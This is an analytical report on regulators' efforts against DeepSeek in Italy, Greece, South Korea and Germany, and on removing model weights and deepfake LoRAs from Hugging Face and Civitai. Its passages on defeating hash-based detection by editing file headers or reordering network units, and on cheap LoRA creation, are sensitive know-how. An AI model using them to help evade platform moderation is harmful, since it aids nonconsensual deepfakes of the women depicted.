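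DeepSeek had 90 days to add permanent warnings in Italian and translate its terms of use. It also promised to show the Italian terms to anyone visiting from an Italian IP address. AGCM said this would be the first time DeepSeek had adapted its site for a particular country. Breaking the commitments could bring a fine of €10,000 to €10 million. AGCM (2026) confirmed on 30 April that the Italian warnings had appeared below the chat window.

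Fifteen months after the Garante prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, the company was therefore still serving them, now with warnings in Italian that another Italian authority had required. If DeepSeek can recognise an Italian IP address to show a visitor the Italian terms, it can use the same check to block the visitor. Some people would get round this with a VPN, which hides a user's location, but most would probably not bother.

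The case also produced a dispute over who should regulate the chatbot. AGCom enforces the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets the duties of online intermediaries, in Italy. It told AGCM that DeepSeek works like a search engine and so comes under the DSA. AGCM disagreed, noting that DeepSeek searches the web only if the user turns that function on, and can write a poem or explain Pythagoras' theorem without searching. The DSA also covers a search engine only as a kind of intermediary service, and AGCM thought AGCom had not shown that DeepSeek was such a service. AGCom reserved the right to open its own case. If AGCom is right, Italy has another set of rules to use against the hosted service, though Longo notes that the DSA doesn't deal explicitly with privacy.

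### Greece's demand for a representative

The Greek data protection authority opened an investigation in February 2025, after the civil society group Homo Digitalis asked it to. On 21 May it issued an interim ruling requiring DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, as Digital Policy Alert's *Greece* records. On 28 May DeepSeek told the authority that it had appointed Prighter EU Rep GmbH, a firm in Vienna. The authority closed its investigation the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert.

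The Garante had identified the same breach in January but responded by prohibiting all processing of Italians' data. The Greek authority made one demand, and anyone could see whether DeepSeek had met it. Christakis and Raj conclude that authorities may get faster results by concentrating on clear duties like this one than by investigating everything a company does with data.

The Greek case supports them on speed, but the authority got very little. DeepSeek had to hire a firm that professionally represents foreign companies, but it did not have to move any data or change its chatbot. European users and authorities gained an EU address to write to, which they had lacked for four months, but they still depended on a company in Hangzhou to act on their letters. The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May to withdraw its apps from the German stores. The company did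 not do so, and in late June the commissioner had to turn to Apple and Google.

### South Korea's inspection

DeepSeek's service reached South Korea on 15 January 2025. On 31 January, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) emailed questions to DeepSeek because the company had no representative there. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account when it launched its service worldwide. On the commission's recommendation, it withdrew the app from the Korean stores on 15 February, at 6 p.m. according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*.

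This stopped only new downloads. As in Italy, people who already had the app could keep using it. In Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*, the commission's vice-chairman urges these users to keep personal details out of their prompts until the inspection is over.

The commission used a procedure called a preliminary inspection, in which it looks for serious privacy risks in a service and presses the company to fix them as it goes. By the time it published its findings on 24 April, DeepSeek had already dealt with several of them:

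- The privacy policy had been available only in Chinese and English and did not explain how the company deleted data. DeepSeek submitted a Korean version on 28 March.
- The company had used people's prompts to train its models without offering them a way to refuse. It added an opt-out on 17 March.
- Its terms excluded children under 14, but it had not checked anyone's age at registration. It introduced a check during the inspection.
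- The policy had mentioned collecting "keystroke patterns and rhythms". DeepSeek told the investigators that it had written this before deciding what to collect, and that it had never collected them.

The most serious finding was that DeepSeek had sent users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent (Daum, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*). One of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, which belongs to the group that owns TikTok, received the text of users' prompts and details of their devices and networks. According to The Express Tribune, DeepSeek said it had sent the information to improve the user experience. The commission thought sending the prompts was unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

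The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, find a legal basis for sending data abroad, appoint a domestic representative and improve its security. If DeepSeek accepted these recommendations within ten days, they would count as an official correction order, and it would have to report on how it had carried them out (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). If it refused, the commission could open a formal investigation (Lee, *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea*, 2025).

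DeepSeek published a revised privacy policy on 28 April, and Koreans could download the app again the same day. Christakis and Raj write that the company accepted the recommendations, that it had 60 days to report, and that the commission planned to inspect it at least twice a year. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. The app's return therefore doesn't prove that DeepSeek had done everything the commission wanted. At that point, only Volcano and DeepSeek could know whether the old prompts had been deleted.

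### Why DeepSeek cooperated with some authorities

DeepSeek cooperated more readily in South Korea than in Europe. Christakis and Raj suggest this was because South Korea's sanctions were more credible, its rules on local representatives were stricter, and its market may have mattered more to the company than that of any single European country.

On sanctions, they point to the commission's order in the Kakao Pay case, which required the destruction of an AI model and which an AI developer would certainly have noticed. But the Garante could also threaten heavy penalties, and it had temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI responded by improving its privacy notices and letting users opt out of training, and the Garante lifted the ban within weeks. Such threats work better on a company with business in Europe to lose. Garante Privacy's *Facebook* announces a fine of €805 million for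 Meta, which has offices and advertising revenue there. The Garante would struggle to collect a fine from DeepSeek, but so would the South Korean commission. DeepSeek also cooperated with AGCM, whose maximum fine was lower than the Garante's.

The second explanation depends on a South Korean rule, tightened in April 2025, that a foreign company with a business unit in the country must make that unit its representative. The GDPR lets a company hire an outside firm instead. A local unit would be easier to hold responsible, but DeepSeek told AGCM that it had no offices outside China, so it presumably had no Korean unit for the rule to apply to. DeepSeek had also started cooperating in February, before the rule changed. Christakis and Raj write that it appointed a Korean representative late that month. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*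 reports that the commission was still recommending that it appoint one in April, so the February appointment may have been less formal. By either date, DeepSeek had already admitted its failings and withdrawn the app, so the appointment looks more like a result of its cooperation than a cause.

The value of each market is harder to test without knowing what DeepSeek earned, or hoped to earn, there. Its quick exit from the Italian app stores suggests that it didn't mind losing new Italian users. But it then released its first country-specific version of its site in Italian, which is odd if Italy hardly mattered to it.

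All three explanations also fit Italy's two cases poorly. The market was the same in both, and the authority with the smaller fines got the better response. The cases differed most in how much each authority wanted DeepSeek to change.

| Authority | What it required | Could DeepSeek comply and keep storing users' data in China? | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garante, Italy | Stop processing the data of people in Italy | No | Revised its privacy policy, but kept serving Italians |
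| AGCM, Italy | Warnings and terms in Italian, and work on reducing hallucinations | Yes | Added the warnings |
| Greek data protection authority | An EU representative | Yes | Appointed one within a week |
| PIPC, South Korea | Delete the prompts sent to Volcano, inform users, and find a legal basis for sending data abroad | Yes | Accepted at least some of the recommendations |

DeepSeek cooperated where it could do so without moving its servers or giving up users. Nam Seok, head of the South Korean commission's investigation division, said that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to inform users or get their permission. A company can fix that with a new privacy policy and a consent screen. The Garante, however, objected to data being stored in China at all. To satisfy it, DeepSeek would probably have had to build a separate service for Europeans or protect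 data in China in a way the Garante would accept.

The procedures also gave DeepSeek different incentives. In South Korea it could get its app back by working through a list of changes. In Italy it had already given up the app, and it could keep the website running without doing anything more. But these are only four cases, and DeepSeek has not explained its choices.

Christakis and Raj add that DeepSeek was small. It was founded in 2023, reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, and lacked the lawyers and compliance staff of a large American company. Authorities in more than a dozen countries were asking about it within weeks. These circumstances make the hasty reply to the Garante easier to understand, but they don't explain why the Italian order was still unresolved a year later, when DeepSeek had a representative in Vienna and lawyers in Milan.

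### Whether Europeans can keep their prompts out of training

South Korean users got their opt-out from training in March 2025. The date for EU users is less clear. Christakis and Raj found no clear opt-out from training for them in DeepSeek's privacy policy of 22 December 2025, only a general right to object to some uses of their data. But Christakis later quoted the same version as giving EU users "the right to opt-out of using your Personal Data for training our models". He added that the terms of use mention a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which users can turn off.

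The later account is more convincing because it quotes the policy directly and identifies the setting. The policy therefore does seem to give Europeans an opt-out. Christakis doubts that European authorities can check whether DeepSeek honours it, since the training happens in China. Turning the setting off also doesn't undo any training on prompts the user entered earlier.

### What the orders meant for the published weights

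None of the three data protection authorities ordered DeepSeek to withdraw or change its published weights. The Garante described DeepSeek as a service the companies run through an "app, website, software and related services". Even if "software" includes the weights, the order prohibits processing only by the two companies, not by others who run R1. The Garante also asked about training data and web scraping, but it has not made a finding that could support an order against the model.

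The South Korean commission did not order DeepSeek to destroy its model, although it knew that DeepSeek had trained on users' prompts and it had ordered another company to destroy a model three months earlier. While DeepSeek's app was still suspended, the commission's chairman, Ko Hak-soo, called companies' use of open-source models "something to be encouraged", as long as the authorities watch for security problems. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*, which reports his remarks, names DeepSeek's model as a leading example of open-source models.

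In February 2025, Luxembourg's data protection authority took the more cautious step of advising people not to install DeepSeek's model files on their organisations' systems, as Christakis and Raj report. The advice was not binding.

AGCM's demand came closest to requiring a change to the weights. DeepSeek committed to filter its training data more carefully and to train its models further so that they hallucinate less. AGCM set no numerical target, so it would be difficult to prove that DeepSeek had broken this commitment. If DeepSeek improves its models and publishes the new weights, people who run them on their own computers will benefit too.

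A foreign developer that published weights but ran no chatbot would be harder for European data protection authorities to reach than DeepSeek was. Article 3(2) of the GDPR applies only if the company offers goods or services to people in the EU, or monitors them, and processes their data in connection with that. People who run the weights themselves send the developer no data, so an authority would have to show that the weights contain personal data and that publishing them counts as offering a service to the people whose data they contain, who may never have heard of the model.

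## Asking app stores to remove the app

DeepSeek did not comply with a request the Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, made on 6 May 2025, so she turned to Apple and Google. Both run their European app stores through Irish companies and have large EU businesses to protect. They could remove DeepSeek's app from their German stores without DeepSeek's help. But the DSA provision Kamp used left the decision to them, and they refused.

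### How the DSA treats an app store

An app store holds apps for their developers and offers them to the public, which makes it a hosting service under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), like a social network. The act's preamble defines illegal content broadly, as any information that is unlawful in itself or relates to an unlawful product, service or activity, whichever law makes it unlawful. Its examples include counterfeit goods and services that break consumer protection law. An app with harmless code could therefore count as illegal content if the service behind it breaches the GDPR.

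Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal content that a customer uploads if it doesn't know about the content. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or block access to keep this immunity. The immunity covers every type of illegal content and every type of liability, according to the recitals in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*. A host can also lose it by taking an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* traces this condition to Court of Justice rulings on Google's advertising service and eBay's marketplace. Apple and Google learn little about what a company in Hangzhou does with its users' data by checking its app for malware, although reviewing apps before offering them might look like an active role.

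A host that loses immunity has one less defence, but a claimant still has to find a law that makes the host responsible for its customer's breach. The GDPR places most of its duties on controllers and on processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. Apple is neither when someone types a question into DeepSeek's app. So even a store that knew of a breach might risk little by keeping the app.

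Immunity also doesn't protect a host from orders. An authority that wants content removed can send the host either a notice or an order:

| | Notice (Article 16) | Order (Article 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | Any person or organisation | A court or authority that has the power to do so under another law |
| What it must contain | Reasons why the content is illegal, its exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith | The legal basis, reasons that cite specific provisions, the exact location, and ways for the store and the developer to challenge it |
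| What the store must do | Confirm receipt, decide promptly and carefully, and tell the sender the result and how to contest it | Comply as the underlying law requires, and tell the authority what it did and when |
| Who decides whether the content is illegal | The store | The authority or court, subject to appeal |

A notice counts as giving the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A notice about a picture of child abuse easily passes this test, but the test is much harder to meet when the illegality depends on how to classify a flow of data between companies. The same test applies whether the notice comes from an authority or anyone else.

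### The Berlin notices and the stores' refusal

Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but chose not to because she could not have enforced the penalty in China (The Edge Singapore, 2025). She had the power to act because DeepSeek had no European branch (The Star, *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek*, 2025).

In May, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June she sent notices to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland. *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025) reports that she coordinated this step with the authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen. She also informed the Federal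 Network Agency, which enforces the DSA in Germany.

The notices relied on Chapter V of the GDPR, which restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU. A company can transfer data to a country if the European Commission has decided that the country protects data adequately, but the Commission has made no such decision for China. Without one, the company usually needs "appropriate safeguards" under Article 46, such as standard contract clauses, and the people concerned must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. Kamp found that DeepSeek had given her office no convincing evidence of protection equivalent to the EU's. She pointed out that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek's users have no remedies in China like those the EU guarantees.

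In August the app was still in the German stores. Google had said it did not intend to remove it, and Apple had not replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025). The commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025* (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit), records that both companies had refused by the end of the year but does not give their reasons. Neither company appears to have published any.

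The annual report announces a complaint under Article 20 of the DSA, which requires a platform to reconsider its decision free of charge and without relying on software alone. If the complaint failed, Kamp could take the dispute to an independent settlement body under Article 21, but such a body cannot impose a binding solution, so neither step would force a store to remove the app. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google* (2025) lists nothing after the June notices, and no result of the planned complaint seems to be public.

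Regulators could still examine how the stores handled the notices. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) receives complaints about platforms that don't remove content. Most concern very large platforms based or represented in Ireland, and the agency forwards these to its Irish counterpart. A complaint about Apple or Google would probably also go to the Irish regulator, which could check whether the store had considered the notice carefully and explained how to contest the outcome. A store can do both and still refuse to remove the app. The Commission can also question the largest platforms itself, as it has done with app stores over nudification apps.

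### Whether DeepSeek transfers data to China

One of Christakis's two objections to the Berlin notices is that Kamp accused DeepSeek of breaking a rule that doesn't apply to it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises the article that makes both objections.

Data can reach China without a transfer in the legal sense. EDPB guidelines from 2021 set three conditions for a transfer under Chapter V. The exporting company must be subject to the GDPR for that processing, it must disclose the data to another controller or a processor, and the recipient must be outside the EU. When a user in Berlin types a question about herself, she sends the data straight to DeepSeek, so no company has exported them. The first example in the guidelines covers a foreign company that collects data directly from people in the EU, and the EDPB concludes that Chapter V does not apply. DeepSeek's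 privacy policy, which Christakis quotes, also describes the collection as direct.

As a result, a German company that sends customers' questions to a Chinese chatbot provider needs safeguards under Chapter V, but the provider can collect the same questions directly from the same people without those safeguards. The law treats the two cases differently because the provider is itself bound by the GDPR, while the recipient of a transfer may not be. This is of little practical help to a regulator that can't collect a fine from the provider.

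Kamp's best reply is in her annual report, which places the breach at a later step, when DeepSeek passes the data on to Chinese processors. DeepSeek could not show her office that the data remain protected when it does so. This disclosure appears to meet all three conditions. DeepSeek is subject to the GDPR because it offers its service to Germans, the processors are separate companies, and they are outside the EU. The June press release also mentioned Chinese processors but did not explain why they mattered.

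The South Korean commission's finding about the prompts sent to Volcano gives this account some support. But it concerned Korean users, and DeepSeek had stopped sending them about a month before Kamp's request. She does not seem to have publicly named the processors that receive Germans' data.

Her reply also makes the case much narrower. If the breach is the use of outside processors, DeepSeek could end it by doing all the work itself in Hangzhou. Germans' questions would still be in China, and the authorities there would have the same access to them.

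Kamp might have had a stronger case under the GDPR's other duties, which Christakis and Raj stress still apply to DeepSeek. But by the time of the notices, the company had appointed an EU representative and revised its privacy policy, so the most obvious breaches had been fixed or were disputed. The best remaining ground for objecting to storage in China was probably security, which Italy's Garante had relied on.

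### Whether a notice can settle a dispute like this

Christakis also objects that a notice is the wrong instrument even if DeepSeek did break the GDPR. A notice doesn't compel removal, but it pressures Apple and Google to judge a complex privacy dispute that authorities and courts should decide. If authorities in different countries send conflicting notices, a store may treat the same app as illegal in one member state and lawful in another, even though no authority has made a binding decision.

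In her annual report, Kamp calls the notices a "pragmatic" way of using the EU's digital laws together against serious breaches. Her office had already done much of the stores' work by examining the service and explaining at length why it thought the data flows were unlawful. The DSA's definition of illegal content does not exclude data protection violations.

The act's preamble supports both sides to some extent. It provides that only EU data protection law governs the protection of personal data, which favours keeping such disputes out of the DSA. But it adds that the DSA applies to issues that other EU laws with the same objectives don't fully address. The GDPR has no procedure for an app store that distributes someone else's unlawful service, so Kamp could argue that the DSA fills the gap.

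A bigger problem for her is the requirement that a host can recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A specialist in data protection law and a data protection authority disagreed about whether the alleged breach was even possible, so Google's lawyers could hardly have settled the question from the notice alone. Both stores could therefore refuse with little risk to their immunity.

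Kamp would have had a stronger case if she had first issued a formal decision against DeepSeek, as the Garante did. DeepSeek could have challenged the decision in court. If it hadn't, or if it had lost, she could have attached the decision to her notices, and the stores would not have had to work out whether the service was lawful.

In December 2025 the Court of Justice gave authorities another possible argument when it ruled in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace was responsible under the GDPR for a woman's personal data in a user's advertisement. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* argues that people can now more credibly claim that hosts have no immunity for content that breaches the GDPR and must check uploads in advance. But the marketplace had itself published the woman's data. DeepSeek's page in an app store contains no data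 about its German users, and the stores don't receive their prompts. To use the ruling, Kamp would have to show that Apple and Google share responsibility for what DeepSeek does after someone installs the app, which seems implausible.

### What a binding order would need

Christakis accepts that authorities need some way to deal with companies that ignore them and have no European office. His example is Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from pictures on the web. Several European authorities have fined it without getting it to comply. He proposes that authorities normally use their GDPR powers. If a company without an EU base still refuses to cooperate after they have tried everything else, they could send the intermediary a binding Article 9 order, which would be open to appeal.

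DeepSeek might not have met that test in June 2025. It had refused Kamp's request but had at least partly done what the Greek and South Korean authorities wanted. Kamp had not imposed a fine or, as far as her published statements show, issued a formal prohibition. Under Christakis's proposal, she would probably have had to issue one first and wait to see whether DeepSeek obeyed.

She would also have needed a law that let her give orders to an app store. Article 9 sets out what an order must contain and requires the store to report what it has done, but the power to issue the order has to come from another law. The GDPR gives authorities powers mainly over controllers and processors. The Garante had faced a similar gap in its powers over Italy's internet providers. Unless German law already contained a suitable power, parliament would have to create one.

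The order could cover only as much territory as strictly necessary. Under the DSA's preamble, that is normally the issuing authority's own country, but an order can go further if the content is illegal under EU law. The GDPR is EU law, so one authority could in principle seek removal throughout the Union. This would avoid differing national decisions, but would let one authority decide for countries whose own authorities might disagree. An order from Berlin could also cover too little territory, because the stores offer apps by country and Berlin is one of 16 German states, each with its own authority for private companies. An order for the whole of Germany might need the other states' agreement or matching orders from them.

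A court would then ask whether the order was proportionate. Bennett (2026), in *Why Europe Could Block X Over Grok Scandal But Probably Won't*, reviews the case law on restricting access to online content. The Court of Justice requires a fair balance between the rights affected, including freedom of expression, and has held that website blocks must be strictly targeted so that they don't stop people from lawfully getting information. Bennett concludes that blocking all of X would probably fail this test. Removing one app is a much smaller intervention, and Germans could still use the website. But DeepSeek could question why the order was necessary if the same data would reach China through a browser.

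Even a valid order wouldn't always lead to immediate removal. BCLP's *The EU Digital Services Act through a GDPR lens* describes draft EDPB guidelines under which a provider that processes personal data to carry out an order must first check that the order meets the DSA's requirements. Apple would have a reason to return an order that omits its legal basis or describes the app vaguely. Apple would also have to inform DeepSeek of the order and of its right to challenge it.

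### What remains available after a delisting

If Apple and Google had agreed to Kamp's request, they would have stopped new downloads from their German stores. Some people would then have lost interest. DeepSeek had reached the top of Apple's free chart in the United States in early 2025, and a high chart position brings an app users who weren't looking for it. But Germans who wanted DeepSeek would have had several other ways to get it.

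People who already had the app could have kept using it, as they did in Italy and South Korea after it was removed from the stores there. A delisted app normally gets no more updates through the store, so those users might have missed security fixes. Their data would have kept going to China until they deleted the app or DeepSeek blocked their access.

DeepSeek's website offers much the same chatbot, and users can add a shortcut to it to their phone's home screen, where it looks like an app. Stopping access to the website would take a separate order to DeepSeek or to internet providers. The DSA allows national regulators to seek blocks on services that break its rules, but Bennett noted in January 2026 that none had yet used the power. It may not cover DeepSeek, since two Italian authorities disagreed about whether the chatbot is an intermediary service. Some users would also get around a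 block with VPNs. Bennett cites research by the British regulator Ofcom, which found that VPN use in the UK rose to 1.5 million people a day in the month after websites had to start checking ages.

App stores decide which apps to show largely by the country of the user's account. A German with an account registered in Austria could still download DeepSeek unless the order covered Austria too. Android users can bypass Google's store by installing an app from a file on a website. Apple has traditionally been stricter, but since 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required it to allow other app marketplaces on iPhones. Each marketplace that carried DeepSeek would need its own notice or order.

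A phone maker can also install an app before selling the phone, or build DeepSeek's model into its own assistant. In either case the customer downloads nothing, and an authority would have to deal with the manufacturer.

Other companies' apps can use the same weights. A firm in Frankfurt could run R1 on its own servers and offer it through an app under a different name, and Kamp's objection to DeepSeek would not apply. This is a reasonable outcome if the problem is where people's questions are sent. But if an authority objects to the model's answers or to what the weights contain, removing DeepSeek's app does almost nothing, because the Frankfurt firm can still download the weights from a hosting platform.

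## Removing weights from hosting platforms

An authority that wanted to stop the Frankfurt firm from downloading R1 would have to approach Hugging Face, which stores the weights and lets anyone download them. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that the site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Civitai, a smaller site, specialises in image generators. Either site can delete a file in minutes, but the effect depends on what the file is and whether the site can recognise copies uploaded later.

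### What a host can delete

Hugging Face keeps each model's weights and description in a repository, a folder with its own web address. If it deletes the repository, people and programs can no longer download the weights from that address, but anyone who already has the file keeps it. The host can also take a milder step, such as making users log in and accept conditions before downloading, or a harsher one, such as closing the uploader's account.

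Many derivatives of image models are LoRAs, short for low-rank adaptations. An image model consists largely of big grids of numbers. To teach it a particular person's face, a user leaves each original grid W alone and trains two much narrower grids, B and A, whose product adjusts it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The uploader publishes only these small grids, and other users load them alongside the original model. A host that deletes the LoRA therefore leaves the original untouched. If it deletes the original instead, anyone who has a copy of both can still use the LoRA.

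A Space is a demo program that a user uploads to Hugging Face, which runs it on its own computers. Visitors type a prompt or upload a picture in their browser and receive an image, but not the weights. Stopping a Space cuts off all its visitors at once, as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 did to that model's users. But the weights a Space uses are often in another user's repository, and anyone can build a new Space from them.

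### Why file fingerprints miss altered copies

A host that has deleted a file can block exact copies of it because they all have the same hash, a short code calculated from every byte in the file. Changing a single byte produces a completely different hash. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* mentions that Civitai identifies all its models by SHA-256, a common type of hash. Checking a new upload against a list of banned hashes takes very little computation, and the host doesn't need to know what the model does.

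Hash matching is easy to get around. Many model files begin with a text header, so an uploader can change the hash by adding a word there, without touching the weights. People also alter files for ordinary reasons, such as making a model fit on a smaller graphics card, and these edits also change the hash.

| Change to the model | What happens to its numbers | Does the old hash match? | Would comparing the weights reveal the link? |
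|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to another file format | They stay the same, but the file arranges them differently | No | Yes |
| Compression from 16 bits to 4 bits per number | Each is rounded to one of 16 levels | No | Usually |
| Merging with another model | Each becomes a mixture, such as 0.6 of one model's number plus 0.4 of the other's | No | Often |
| Distillation into a new model | The new model has its own numbers, learned from the old one's answers | No | No |

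A host would compare each weight in an uploaded model with the weight in the same position in a banned one and measure how close they are. It would have to keep the banned models and repeat the comparison for each upload of a similar design. To avoid detection, an uploader could reorder the units inside the network, which changes the positions of the weights but not the model's answers.

The comparison can also mislead. If a user merges a LoRA of a real woman into a lawful image model and uploads the result, most of the weights will hardly have changed, so the host will find that the upload closely resembles a lawful model. Conversely, a banned model that someone has since trained to refuse sexual requests will still resemble the banned original.

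The alternative is to run the model and check its output. To test a LoRA, the host needs the right original model and often a particular word that triggers the likeness. Testing for child abuse imagery could itself create illegal images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) investigates how to tell, without generating such images, whether someone fine-tuned an image model on them. It also points out that uploaders may disguise the prompts that produce the images, which makes testing harder.

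### The hosts' legal position

Hugging Face and Civitai are hosting services under the DSA, like app stores, so they must respond to notices and orders. Because they also show users' uploads to the public, they count as online platforms, which must handle complaints about their decisions and suspend users who frequently upload manifestly illegal content. Most of these extra duties don't apply to companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover, and Civitai may be small enough to qualify for this exemption. Hugging Face seems to accept that it is an online platform. ConductAtlas' *DSA Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement for EU Users* describes a clause in Hugging Face's content policy that lets EU users take a dispute to a certified settlement body, an option the DSA requires only online platforms to offer.

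Neither host appears to be among the very large platforms that the European Commission supervises directly. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the Commission's latest three designations, in August 2026, brought the number of very large platforms and search engines to 28. Hugging Face's 18 million users worldwide are well below the threshold, but this isn't conclusive because the DSA also counts people who visit without an account. As things stand, national regulators supervise both companies, and neither has to assess the risks of its service every year. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, so its regulator is probably France's Arcom.

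A regulator can't order a hosting platform to inspect everything its users upload, because Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act rules out general monitoring duties. Someone has to identify a particular file and explain why it is illegal, which is hard for a general-purpose model such as DeepSeek's R1.

Removal under the GDPR should be easier when the file is a LoRA trained on a named woman's photographs to reproduce her face. The EDPB's reasoning about models that imitate one person's voice also applies to such a file, so it would probably count as personal data. Anyone who publishes it would then need a legal basis, and an uploader who never asked her would struggle to find one. The *Russmedia* ruling, which made a marketplace responsible for a woman's data in a user's advertisement, also suits a platform hosting these files much better than it suits an app store. No data protection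 authority appears to have tried this argument yet.

American law protects hosts more. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing a website over content that someone else provided, with exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property law and a few other areas. This protection probably covers a weights file that a user uploaded. It is less certain to cover a Space, because Hugging Face's own computers generate the picture, and a company can lose its protection by helping to create unlawful content.

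CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026) notes that the federal Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to take down a sexual deepfake. A victim could use the Act to get an example image removed from a model's page, but not to remove the weights, because a weights file isn't an image. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that the United States had not explicitly banned distributing tools for making such images, and that Britain had passed a ban that was not yet in force.

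Hugging Face doesn't need a legal reason to delete a model. According to ConductAtlas, its terms of service let it remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion". Most removals so far have depended on this discretion, a developer's request or commercial pressure.

### The removals of LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Meta tried to use copyright law to get leaked weights taken down. In February 2023 it offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted the weights as a torrent, which lets downloaders fetch pieces of a file from one another without a central site. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and to GitHub, where programmers share code, and got some copies and download tools removed, but it had no equivalent way to stop the torrent. At least one complete copy, converted to another format, stayed on Hugging Face long afterwards.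 In July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Copyright requests are quick because the host usually removes the file before the parties argue their case. ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process* describes how an uploader to Hugging Face can contest a removal. Hugging Face may then restore the file unless the claimant goes to court within 14 US business days. It is unsettled whether American copyright protects weights, since a computer, rather than a person, sets their values. Even if it does, DeepSeek couldn't use a copyright request to remove copies of R1, because the model's MIT licence lets everyone copy it.

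In August 2024, Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from its official page on Hugging Face without giving a public reason. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory had found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, the source of the model's training data, and recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards.

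Other users still had the weights and uploaded them to Hugging Face again under a new account, as the licence allowed. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that a few months later the model had over 3 million downloads a month on the site. The main effect of Runway's decision was that programs had to fetch the model from a different address. Hugging Face knew where the new copy was and left it up, so the case doesn't show what a host could have done if it had been determined to keep the model off its site.

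### Almost 35,000 models of real people

To find out how easily people could get models built to imitate someone, Hawkins and his colleagues used Civitai's programming interface to collect every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 downloads each. Four in five of the models were LoRAs. Some of the women depicted were not well known, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

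The researchers didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer what the models were for. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy", but only 0.2% were tagged "nude". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit labels. But its rules mainly covered the pictures on a model's page, so a model could stay on the site if its example images weren't sexual. Download figures also don't reliably measure harm, because one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures.

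The researchers labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models from both sites by hand. Flux is an image model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They identified 2,083 as deepfake models, of which 96% imitated women and only 197 were on Hugging Face. But the search relied on names and descriptions, so it would have missed a LoRA described only as "Test model". It also left out models with few downloads.

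Hawkins and colleagues found that a single user had uploaded 975 of the Civitai models, while almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed just one. Closing a few accounts would therefore remove many files, though not most of them. They also found guides explaining how to make a new LoRA from 20 photographs in about 15 minutes, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, an expensive gaming card that ordinary consumers can buy. A host can remove a convenient ready-made file, but anyone with the card and the photographs can make a replacement.

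Civitai had more success against models optimised for child abuse material. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload them and was removing another 5 to 10 a month. The researchers found no models on the site designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. Their method couldn't detect models with misleading names, but the result suggests that a host that actively looks for such models can keep them from being openly listed.

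### Payment companies and the move to Hugging Face

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people under pressure from payment processors that didn't want to be associated with such material. It then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to data that Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich gave to 404 Media. No authority's action against a model host seems to have removed nearly as many.

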